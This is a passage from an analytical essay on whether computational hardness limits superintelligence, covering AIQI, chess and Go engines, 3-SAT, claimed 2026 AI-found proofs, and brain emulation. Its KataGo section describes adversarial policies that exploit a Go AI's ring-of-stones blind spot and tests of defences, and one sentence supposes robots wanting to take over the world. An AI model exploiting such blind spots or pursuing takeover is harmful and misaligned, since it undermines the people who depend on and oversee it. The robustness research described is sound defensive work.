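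Kim and Lee also propose an agent, AIQI, that has no model of its environment. It predicts only how much reward will follow each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction except when it explores at random. In a task where it looks 12 cycles ahead, it must wait 12 cycles to learn whether a prediction was right. It therefore uses 12 predictors in turn, and each receives the result of its last prediction before making another.

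There is a proof that AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best still attainable, if its predictors include the correct one for its own behaviour. AIXI has no such guarantee for margins below a quarter of the maximum reward, because it may stop exploring too soon. If a random action by AIQI destroys something valuable, the guarantee covers only the reward that can still be attained afterwards.

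AIQI also learns poorly from watching others. Suppose it watched a chess novice who opened well but usually lost because of later mistakes. It would predict a loss after that opening and avoid playing it, even if it could have played the rest of the game well. An agent with a model of chess could work out that the opening was good.

Kim and Lee tested AIQI-CTW, a version that predicts rewards with context trees, against MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid, running each experiment eight times. AIQI-CTW did better on all three for the same running time, because it spends much less time on each decision. To keep the running time manageable, they cut MC-AIXI-CTW's lifetime, and on the grid they allowed it 40 simulations per decision instead of the 500 that Veness and colleagues used. They note that MC-AIXI-CTW can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation.

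The result is evidence that learned predictions can be a better use of limited computation than search, at least on small problems. All three problems come from the 2010 paper, and Kim and Lee did not try Pac-Man. AIQI-CTW still relies on context trees of limited depth, so it couldn't predict the bell either.

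## Chess and Go programs: superhuman play without exact solutions

MC-AIXI-CTW, which combines learned predictions with selective search, needed half a million cycles to play tic-tac-toe well. Chess and Go programs also combine the two, and the best of them beat every human. These programs are the best-tested case of machines that far exceed people even though they have to approximate, but they aren't superintelligences, since each plays only one game or a few.

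### More games than anyone can search

In 1950, Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ possible chess games, which equals Lloyd's limit on the number of operations the observable universe can have performed. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about 1,000 ways for both sides to move once. A typical game lasts about 40 moves a side, which gives 1,000⁴⁰, or 10¹²⁰, games. Many games pass through the same positions, so there are fewer positions than games, but still about 5 × 10⁴⁴ in chess and 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ in Go.

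In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect play in chess on an n × n board takes time that grows exponentially with n. Their result holds whether or not P equals NP. But like other asymptotic proofs, it does not show how much computation perfect play would take on the ordinary 8 × 8 board.

### Exact solutions, with help from guesses

Researchers have solved some simpler games. A game is weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play from the starting position and a practical strategy that guarantees it, and strongly solved if they know the result for every position.

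Jonathan Schaeffer weakly solved checkers in 2007 by proving that perfect play leads to a draw. Dozens of computers had worked on the problem for 18 years, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*. Checkers has 5 × 10²⁰ positions, and Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello* puts Othello at 10²⁸, 20 million times as many.

Takizawa's 2023 preprint, *Othello is Solved*, reports that perfect play in Othello also leads to a draw. His computers searched about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions, only one for every 6.5 billion that exist. At the speed he gives, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years to do this.

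A method called alpha-beta search let Takizawa skip the rest. Suppose Black has already found a move that guarantees a draw. If White has a winning reply to another of Black's moves, that move is worse, and the program can ignore White's other replies to it. The answer is still exact, but the method saves the most computation when the program examines the best moves first, so the savings depend on good guesses. Takizawa used an existing Othello program, Edax, to estimate the values of nearly three million early positions. These estimates proved nothing by themselves, but they made the proof feasible by narrowing down which positions to solve. He picked 2,587 that would together prove a draw if the estimates were right, and all 2,587 estimates were.

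His program never loses, but it may not take full advantage of an opponent's mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) describes a stricter standard, covering the positions that can arise when at least one player plays perfectly. The work has so far met this standard for Othello on a 6 × 6 board.

In chess, exact solutions cover only the end of the game. In 2012 Russian researchers used a Moscow supercomputer to solve endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings. A later version of the resulting tables covers about 424 trillion positions and fills about 18 terabytes. In some positions, the winning side needs more than 500 moves to force checkmate. But a game starts with 32 pieces, and Takizawa thinks that even weakly solving chess might require theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

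### AlphaZero and Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of the final result. A tree search like MC-AIXI-CTW's then looks ahead, but it evaluates each new position with the network instead of playing random moves from it, as MC-AIXI-CTW does.

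The search also favours moves that the network gives a high probability (Silver, 2018). The bonus for trying a rarely tried move is proportional to its probability, so a move at 40% gets 400 times the bonus of one at 0.1%. The search therefore spends little time on most legal moves.

During training, the network learned to predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. A better network improved the search, which gave the network better examples to learn from. For chess, training took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and AlphaZero played about 44 million games.

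DeepMind then matched AlphaZero against Stockfish 8, a leading chess engine that judged positions by rules people had written. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6, according to chess24, and the rest were draws. Google DeepMind (2018) reports that AlphaZero searched about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still came out ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, but *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* notes that it fell behind with a thirtieth.

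These figures overstate AlphaZero's efficiency, because its network did far more arithmetic per position than Stockfish's rules did. They are still good evidence that evaluating fewer positions carefully can work better than evaluating many quickly.

In 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network small enough to keep the search fast, and they later removed the program's hand-written rules for judging positions. Stockfish has since won most of the major computer championships, ahead of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The best engines are rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists, while the highest rating a human has reached is 2,882. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but top players stopped playing serious matches against engines on equal terms years ago.

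So the best balance between judgement and search wasn't settled in 2018. It depends on the hardware, as Russell and Subramanian's theory of bounded optimality would suggest. Leela's large network needs graphics processors, while Stockfish runs on ordinary CPUs.

### Good moves without looking ahead

In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well a program could play chess by judgement alone. They had Stockfish estimate the value of every legal move in the positions from 10 million human games. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) on the resulting examples, of which there were about 15 billion. On each turn, the network rates every legal move once, and the program plays the one with the highest rating.

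Against people on the website Lichess, the program reached a rating of 2,895 in blitz (fast chess), which is grandmaster level. Against other programs there, it reached only about 2,300. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that programs exploit its occasional tactical errors more than people do, and that people tend to resign lost positions that the network might have failed to win. It sometimes played aimlessly in winning positions because it scored many moves almost equally high. Its input was also limited to the current position, so it couldn't detect when it was about to repeat a position for the third time, which allows the opponent to claim a draw.

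The network still depends on earlier search, because Stockfish searched to produce the training examples. But most positions in a new game were not in those examples, so the network can't look up Stockfish's answers. It has learned regularities that replace much of the calculation, as human experts seem to have done.

### What grandmasters share with engines

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master's advantage disappeared. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces and that these groups bring plausible moves to mind.

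Grandmasters and AlphaZero both rely on learned patterns to decide which moves deserve attention, but AlphaZero examines far more positions. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision, VentureBeat reported. AlphaZero examines 3.6 million in one minute, and the human is still far more efficient per position examined.

AlphaZero's moves can also conflict with human judgement. Yoshiharu Habu, a shogi champion quoted by Google DeepMind, observed that AlphaZero sometimes moves its king to the centre of the board. This goes against shogi theory and looks dangerous to a human, yet AlphaZero stays in control.

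People can learn some of the chess concepts AlphaZero uses. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues at DeepMind and Oxford reported extracting concepts from its network by comparing the network's internal activity for lines of play it selected with its activity for those it rejected. They kept concepts that another network could learn from examples and that seemed to be absent from human games. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

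With only four players, the study can't distinguish learning a concept from getting used to a certain style of puzzle. It does suggest that part of AlphaZero's advantage consists of ideas that humans can grasp. However, the selection of concepts favoured such ideas, because the researchers had discarded concepts that the other network couldn't learn.

### Two stones

In Go, a weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, so handicap games roughly measure how far ahead machines are. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, with a two-stone handicap worth about 18 points. He chose two stones because he thought that humans couldn't win an even game and that three stones would give him the advantage, as Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*.

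Shin lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. Some analysts had thought a human might need a six-stone handicap, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). KataGo had 20 seconds a move, reportedly enough to consider 26,000 variations, while Shin had five hours for each game. Shin said he still couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

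He won the second game partly by leaving KataGo less to calculate. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, he followed a standard sequence of more than 50 moves without error, which settled a quarter of the board. He also said that KataGo doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. This is probably because it learned by playing itself, and a trap that only a human would fall into rarely works against an equally strong program.

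Human players have also improved by studying with these programs. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commented on the match, thought that without the past ten years of this training, even a three-stone handicap would hardly have been enough.

### A trick that beats KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that searched enough to be much stronger than the best humans. Yet human amateurs can beat this adversary, because it plays Go badly and wins only by exploiting a particular weakness in KataGo.

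In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. A human would see the danger and could save the group. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

More search helps, but less than one might expect. The amount of search is measured in visits, one for each simulated line of play.

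| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

A search of ten million visits takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The search relies on the network to judge the positions where it stops, so if the network misjudges the ring of stones in all of them, examining more positions doesn't help. To correct the error, the search has to look far enough ahead to reach the capture.

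The trick is simple enough for a person to learn. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks almost always beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of games against them at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested several defences against newly trained attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The table gives their results, all at 65,536 visits, about a thousand times what an ordinary KataGo network needs for superhuman play. The first figure comes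 from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research.

| Defence | Win rate of a new attack |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made ring positions, December 2023 network | 27% |
| The same, with more positions added, May 2024 network | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | 42% |
| A different kind of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

The attacks differ in design and training time, so the table doesn't rank the defences. All of them used some version of the ring. The versions look similar to a human, but a network that had learned to handle one could still lose to another. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position.

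KataGo's developer had suggested that its original type of network judges groups by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer's losses count against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. They think the problem may be solvable, because defending against any one known attack takes little computation and training on a large enough collection of attacks might work. But in the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to defend against them.

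Takizawa's Othello program can't have this kind of blind spot, because his proof covers every reply an opponent can make. KataGo has no such guarantee, and playing millions of games did not reveal which positions it misjudged. Its error also fits Armstrong's worry about heuristics that nobody recognises. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited the weakness before them.

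### From games to open environments

Chess and Go refute the claim that hard problems always keep machines near human ability. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this point against the technologist Nathan Myhrvold, who argued that computationally hard problems would keep people in work. He cited chess and Go as successes for AI, but both games are hard in the sense he meant.

It is less clear that the same methods would work elsewhere. AlphaZero's 44 million practice games would take a person about 5,000 years at one an hour. The program could play them in nine hours because a computer can simulate chess exactly, and losing a game does almost no harm. The rules also determine who has won. Mathematics with an automatic proof checker has some of these advantages, but a company planning a new product has few of them. Errors in its forecasts may grow the further ahead it looks, and it may have to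 wait years for one result.

Games may also understate how far a machine could surpass people, because no player can do better than perfect play. No intelligence can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe. The best chess engines draw most of their games against each other unless organisers make them start from unbalanced positions, which suggests that they may be close to perfect play. A task such as designing medicines may leave more room for improvement, so a machine's two-stone lead in Go doesn't show how large its lead could be there.

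Tseng and colleagues expect blind spots to be harder to remove in open environments than in Go, where an attacker has a limited set of legal moves. One reason to doubt this is that their attackers could practise against a fixed copy of KataGo for as long as they liked, whereas a system in use could learn from its first few losses. But operators often run many identical copies of a system without updating them after every failure. Every copy would then have the same weakness, which is a drawback of the easy copying that Griffiths counts as an advantage of machines.

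## 3-SAT: whether hard problems cap what a superintelligence can do

Chess and Go are only two problems, and a sceptic could say that games suit machines unusually well. The general version of the argument is about NP-complete problems, usually illustrated with 3-SAT, a puzzle about true-or-false choices.

Suppose a dispatcher has to decide which of three drivers, Ann, Ben and Cleo, will work tomorrow, subject to three rules:

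$$(A \lor B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor C) \land (\lnot A \lor \lnot B \lor \lnot C)$$

$A$ is true if Ann works, and the other letters work the same way. The symbol ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and a roster has to make every clause true. Each clause rules out one of the eight possible rosters. The first excludes the roster where nobody works, the second excludes the one where only Ann and Ben work, and the third excludes the one where all three work. The other five rosters satisfy the formula.

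3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula of this kind, with any number of variables and clauses, can be true. Checking a proposed answer is quick, but the number of possible answers doubles with each added variable. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that the problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for planning routes, drawing up timetables and finding short mathematical proofs.

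A program can solve 3-SAT without trying every answer. Of the eight ways to set the three variables in a clause, one always fails, so the program can try only the other seven and move on to the next clause. This takes about 1.913ⁿ steps for n variables instead of 2ⁿ. In 1998, Ramamohan Paturi and three colleagues published a much faster method, which sets the variables in random order and guesses a value only when it can't easily deduce one from the clauses. Later analysis showed that it takes about 1.307ⁿ steps on the hardest formulas, and for years nobody improved on that by more than a tiny amount.

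The table shows the largest formula each method is guaranteed to solve in 10¹⁸ steps (32 years at a billion steps per second) and in a million times as many, ignoring constant factors. The last row is a hypothetical method, included for comparison.

| Steps for n variables | Variables with 10¹⁸ steps | Variables with 10²⁴ steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | about 60 | about 80 |
| 1.913ⁿ | about 64 | about 85 |
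| 1.307ⁿ | about 155 | about 206 |
| 2 to the power of √n | about 3,600 | about 6,400 |

Someone who only knew the first method would need about 4 × 10²⁸ times as much computation to get from 60 variables to 155.

### From hard problems to small gains

The writer Ramez Naam, like Myhrvold, has used this kind of growth to argue against dramatic forecasts about AI. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen fills in the gaps and states the argument as a series of premises:

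1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent has to solve are at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when the instances are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger instances than the others.
4. Solving a slightly larger instance brings only a slightly greater reward.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small consequences in the long run.

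If so, an AI with far more computing power than people have would change little, and many such AIs together would not change much more.

Naam's main example is chemistry. A dollar buys trillions of times more computing power than it did in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard. He then applies the idea to intelligence. He writes that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a new AI only 70% as intelligent as itself. With twice the team's ability, it could design a mind √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team, and 1.4 is 70% of 2.

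Branwen replies that the AI could copy itself and get a mind 100% as intelligent. That refutes the 70% figure, although a copy is no improvement on the original. A more serious problem is that Naam's model holds computation fixed. Under the same square law, a designer with a million times as much computation could reach a thousand times the intelligence, if intelligence can be measured on such a scale.

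### What the worst case leaves out

By the table, 10¹⁸ steps are enough to solve any formula with about 155 variables, but engineers routinely solve formulas with millions. Branwen quotes the computer scientist Jussi Rintanen on a program that translates planning problems into formulas. One test problem, about satellites, became a formula with nearly 20 million variables and 70 million clauses. The program found a plan in 14.5 seconds, not counting the translation, and never had to undo a guess.

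The two figures are compatible because 155 is a guarantee for every formula of that size, including the hardest. Formulas from planning, chip design or software testing have a structure that modern SAT solvers exploit. A solver guesses a value for one variable, fills in everything that follows from it, and guesses again. When it reaches a contradiction, it works out which guesses caused it and adds a clause that forbids that combination.

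In the drivers' example, suppose the solver guesses that Ann works, makes guesses about 30 unrelated drivers, and then guesses that Ben works. The second clause now requires Cleo to work and the third requires her not to. The solver traces the contradiction to Ann and Ben alone and adds the clause (¬A ∨ ¬B), which means they can't both work. Without that clause, it could run into the same contradiction for each of the roughly one billion combinations of guesses about the other 30 drivers.

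This is partly how people solve a sudoku. They fill in the forced squares, guess when they get stuck, and go back if the guess fails. People don't keep a list of a million forbidden combinations, as a solver can, but they have ideas that a standard solver lacks, such as counting. If there are 11 vans and 10 parking spaces that each hold one van, anyone who can count sees that a van will be left over. Given the same problem as a formula, a standard solver may search for a very long time because it reasons only by combining clauses, while a program with a rule for counting would finish at once. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that refuting such formulas by combining clauses takes exponentially many steps. A commenter on a blog post by Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, says the best solvers are "painfully slow" on such problems.

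Random formulas are hard for a different reason. With few clauses per variable, a random formula has many solutions, and with many clauses, a solver finds contradictions quickly. In between, at about 4.27 clauses per variable, solutions are rare and there is little structure to exploit. At several hundred variables, a solver can fail to prove that one of these formulas has no solution.

So the first premise is false for many practical tasks. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that researchers have found provably shortest tours of up to 85,900 cities. But this reply describes the problems people have met so far and doesn't prove that useful problems are easy. Some problems do have a reason to be easy. In the comments on Aaronson (2019), in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, a reader points out that evolution would favour proteins that fold easily, since a protein that took too long to find its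 shape would be useless to the organism. A chemist designing a new molecule can't rely on evolution to have made the problem easy.

### Settling for a good answer

An agent that can't find the best answer may be able to find one nearly as good. Branwen reports a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.0474% of the shortest. In the 1990s, Sanjeev Arora and Joseph Mitchell showed that for points on a flat map, a polynomial-time method can get within any chosen percentage of the shortest tour, though the running time rises steeply as the percentage shrinks.

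Other problems are hard even to approximate. If each driver's schedule is decided by tossing a coin, a clause with three different drivers is true with probability 7/8, so random guessing satisfies 87.5% of the clauses on average. A dispatcher is unlikely to accept a roster that breaks one rule in eight. But Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that guaranteeing noticeably more than 87.5% is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), even for formulas where some answer satisfies every clause.

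A new result may extend such limits to many more problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than one of the main existing methods is NP-hard. One such problem is dividing people into two groups to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A known method always separates at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best division does. If the conjecture is true, no polynomial-time method can guarantee more unless P equals NP.

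The proof has a certificate in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument. When Aaronson wrote about the proof the day after its release, nobody seemed to have understood it yet. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

Approximation is therefore a strong reply for route-finding problems, but a weaker one for problems in which every constraint must hold. But Håstad's result and the conjecture again concern the worst case, and a solver may do much better on the formulas that arise in practice.

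An agent can also change the problem. Branwen's examples are self-driving cars that measure distances with laser pulses (lidar) instead of matching human eyesight, and warehouses with floor markings that robots use to locate themselves. People do this too when they build roads so that they don't have to plan a way through a forest. A machine has more such options if it can use sensors that a person would find distracting.

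### More computation and small advantages

Branwen disputes the third premise by arguing that complexity theory leaves out constant factors. Two agents' running times may grow at the same rate as instances get larger, yet one agent may still be much faster because it has better code, special-purpose chips or more hardware. He suggests this could let it handle instances several times as large as the other can.

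For a problem that takes n² steps, a million times as much computation allows instances a thousand times as large. For an exponential problem, the gain is much smaller. The first row of the table goes from 60 variables to only 80, and doubling it to 120 would take about 10¹⁸ times the original amount of computation. The third premise is strongest here, and a superintelligence would need a better method or an easier instance to get past this limit.

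The fourth premise is weaker. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second and take most of the prize. Branwen writes that a shipping company that cut its costs by 1 or 2% would have a large advantage over its rivals, because profit margins in the industry are only a few percent. Small advantages also compound when a plan has many steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step plan without error 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time.

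These examples are most convincing where agents compete and only relative performance matters, and less convincing for a task with a fixed difficulty. If a cure requires an exact simulation of 200 particles, a machine that can simulate 80 is not much closer to the cure than one that can simulate 60.

Branwen also compares animals by neuron count. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, 113 times as many as a cat's, and he thinks each added neuron brought less than the one before. Yet humans have reached the Moon and driven many species to extinction. The comparison shows that diminishing returns are compatible with enormous consequences. It is poor evidence about the effect of neuron count itself, since elephants have three times as many neurons as people, and much of what humans have achieved depends on language and on knowledge written down by earlier generations.

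Aaronson, whom Branwen quotes, argues that if P and NP differ, that limits brains as much as computers, so we can't infer from it which will do better. Robots that wanted to take over the world would only need imperfect heuristics that were better than the ones people "picked up from a billion years of evolution", not a fast way to solve every NP problem. The argument from complexity therefore works only if human heuristics are already close to the best possible, and none of the five premises gives a reason to think they are.

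### Problems that people make hard on purpose

Some problems are designed to lack structure that a solver could exploit. In the comments on his 2019 post, Aaronson writes that people sometimes tell him SAT solvers are so good that P equals NP in real life, and he asks them why they aren't rich from mining Bitcoin. A miner has to find an input that a scrambling function turns into a number below a certain threshold. Anyone can check an input with one calculation, but no known method of finding a valid one does much better than trial and error.

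Another commenter objects that even a polynomial-time method might not make anyone rich. Written as a 3-SAT formula, the scrambling function has a few million clauses. With three million clauses, a method that takes n³ steps would need 2.7 × 10¹⁹ of them, or more than 800 years at a billion steps a second. This is a fair objection to using Bitcoin as a test of whether P equals NP, but it doesn't support the claim that today's solvers can handle every practical problem.

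Modern ciphers rely on the same kind of hardness, and approximation doesn't help against them, because a key that is 99% correct doesn't decrypt the message. A superintelligence that never broke a good cipher by calculation might still read the message by attacking the people and machines around the cipher. Branwen lists ways the US National Security Agency has got round encryption, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The agency intercepted computers in the post and put hardware bugs in them, stole keys, and had weaknesses built into software.

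The argument therefore still holds for goals that depend on one exact answer to an unstructured problem and can't be reached any other way. Decrypting an old disk whose owner died without telling anyone the key may be one such goal. Most goals don't meet both conditions, and the same barrier also stops humans from reaching the ones that do.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

All of this assumes that 3-SAT is exponentially hard in the worst case. This unproven assumption is called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH, and Paturi and Russell Impagliazzo of the University of California, San Diego, proposed it in 1999. Under ETH, there is a constant δ greater than zero such that every method for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{\delta n}$ steps on the hardest formulas with n variables, once n is large.

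ETH excludes only subexponential methods, in which the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. An example would be the method in the last row of the table, with an exponent of √n. The hypothesis is therefore weaker than the description in The Standard (2026), which says that computers must try nearly every answer. The method that takes 1.307ⁿ steps is consistent with ETH, with a δ of about 0.39. A method with a δ of 0.001 would also be consistent with it, and could solve every formula with nearly 60,000 variables in 10¹⁸ steps.

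On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a subexponential algorithm. UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that it counts exactly how many variable settings satisfy a formula, for clauses of any fixed length, using only polynomial memory. The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) concerns only whether a formula has a solution, which the count also answers, since any count above zero means that one exists. Hours later Anthropic announced a nearly identical proof. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that both companies' models had arrived at their proofs on 16 October.

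Both proofs have Lean versions. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper does, but *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* (Root.cz) notes that the weaker bound still refutes ETH. If Lean accepts a proof, a mistake in the reasoning is very unlikely, but the formal statement could still differ from the paper's claim. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to check this.

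Impagliazzo and Paturi are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams of MIT, who had publicly doubted ETH for years. They asked OpenAI for all the raw data and wrote that nobody should take their participation as certification, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI agreed to release the data and to pay for a conference. The day before, a panel of mathematicians that advises the company had recommended that AI companies not choose reviewers in advance, because doing so gives some researchers earlier access than others.

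The reviewers had not reached a verdict by 7 November, when *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) appeared. Later that month, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof, which they call elementary and self-contained. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes it as simpler than the companies' proofs and quotes its statement on the use of AI. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem and try out constructions, but they write that the main ideas are theirs. This second, shorter argument makes it considerably more likely that ETH is false, and it is much easier for other specialists to check.

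If the result stands, it would probably hurt theorists more than it would help programmers. Hundreds of papers prove that some problem takes a long time to solve if ETH is true. Those proofs would remain valid, but they would no longer show that the problems take that long. Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara, said that around 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

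Geekweek reports that the new method has very limited practical effect for now because it needs so much computation. As with Hutter search, slower growth in running time doesn't guarantee any practical benefit. If the exponent were 100√n instead of √n, the method would become faster than 1.307ⁿ only above about 67,000 variables, and at that size both would take roughly 10⁷⁸⁰⁰ steps.

A subexponential method for 3-SAT would not necessarily break a cipher either. Suppose a cipher has a 128-bit key and takes 30,000 logic gates to compute. To write the key search as a 3-SAT formula, an engineer uses one variable for each gate and each bit of the key. Even the ideal method, which takes 2^√n steps for n variables, would then need about 2¹⁷⁴ steps, whereas trying every key takes only 2¹²⁸. Impagliazzo told AFP, in the interview published by The Standard, that the result poses no security threat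 at present, though extensions of it might one day call for stronger encryption. Williams thinks the result opens the way to much more efficient computing in many areas.

A subexponential method for 3-SAT would leave P versus NP open, because it could still be slower than any polynomial. In 2019 Aaronson compared P versus NP to a containment building with dozens of layers, and wrote that getting through the first one or two would be the highlight of someone's career. His example of a first layer was a harder relative of 3-SAT about arbitrary logic circuits, where solving the problem for a circuit with n inputs in even 1.99ⁿ steps would be revolutionary. As the cipher shows, a fast method for 3-SAT wouldn't necessarily achieve that speed on circuits with many more gates than inputs.

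### Limits that moved the other way

In the same weeks, AI systems also produced proofs that certain shortcuts do not exist. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that two classes called VP and VNP differ, which Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979. The conjecture concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables both are sums of many products, but the determinant's minus signs let terms cancel, so a computer can calculate the determinant of a 20 × 20 table in a few thousand steps. The best known methods for the permanent of the same table take millions of steps.

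Valiant conjectured that no clever arrangement of additions and multiplications computes the permanent in a polynomial number of operations. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the lower bounds that the two companies claim for a table with n rows:

$$\text{Anthropic: } e^{\Omega((\log n)^{4/3})} \qquad \text{OpenAI: } e^{\Omega((\log n)^{5/4})}$$

Both bounds eventually exceed every polynomial, but they are far below the roughly 2ⁿ operations of the best known method. The symbol Ω also hides a constant. If that constant were 1, Anthropic's bound for a table with 1,000 rows would be about half a million operations, fewer than the table has entries. The bound would exceed n³ only for tables with more than 500 billion rows. The proof would settle a question of principle that had been open for 47 years, but the difficulty of any table that someone might actually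 use would remain almost as uncertain as before.

Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long, and its Lean version, which passed the automatic checks, has about 73,000 lines. No professional mathematician had independently verified the work when kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* appeared. The result covers only calculations built from additions and multiplications.

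The other new limit concerns quantum computers. They can solve some problems with a special mathematical structure, such as finding the prime factors of a number, in far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer. In 2009 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about polynomials that implies this structure is necessary. If the conjecture is true, a quantum computer answering a yes-or-no question about a long string of random bits could not look at the bits vastly fewer times than an ordinary computer needs to on most strings.

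On 6 November, the company Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. Its research system, running on a then-unreleased Anthropic model, found a complete argument on the third day, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The proof passed a check in Lean but had not gone through ordinary peer review. Aaronson considers it correct, though he doesn't fully understand it, as UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem* reports. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he adds that it excludes speed-ups most researchers never expected and doesn't affect the quantum advantages they do expect.

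Forecasts about superintelligence often treat such conjectures as settled. A forecaster who relied on ETH a year earlier would have ruled out methods that now seem to exist, while one who hoped that quantum hardware would speed up every hard search would have expected too much. Even experts are tempted to reason from the methods they know. In 2025 a journal published an article claiming to prove that satisfiability problems require nearly exhaustive search. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article rested on an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms.

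The second premise of the argument for a ceiling has the same weakness, because the size of the instances an agent can solve depends on the methods it knows. If the refutation of ETH holds, AI models found a kind of method that specialists had missed for 27 years, which is a reason not to treat the best human algorithms as the limit for a machine. So far, though, nobody has shown that the new method solves any useful problem faster.

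## A human mind on faster and larger hardware

A better method for 3-SAT would let the same machine solve larger problems. A better machine would also let the same method solve larger problems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers an extreme case of this in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He imagines a whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a human brain in enough detail to think as its owner would, though nobody has built one. In a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), he writes that an emulation running 10,000 times as fast as a brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and that one running a million times as fast could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, so the work would take about 8.8 hours.

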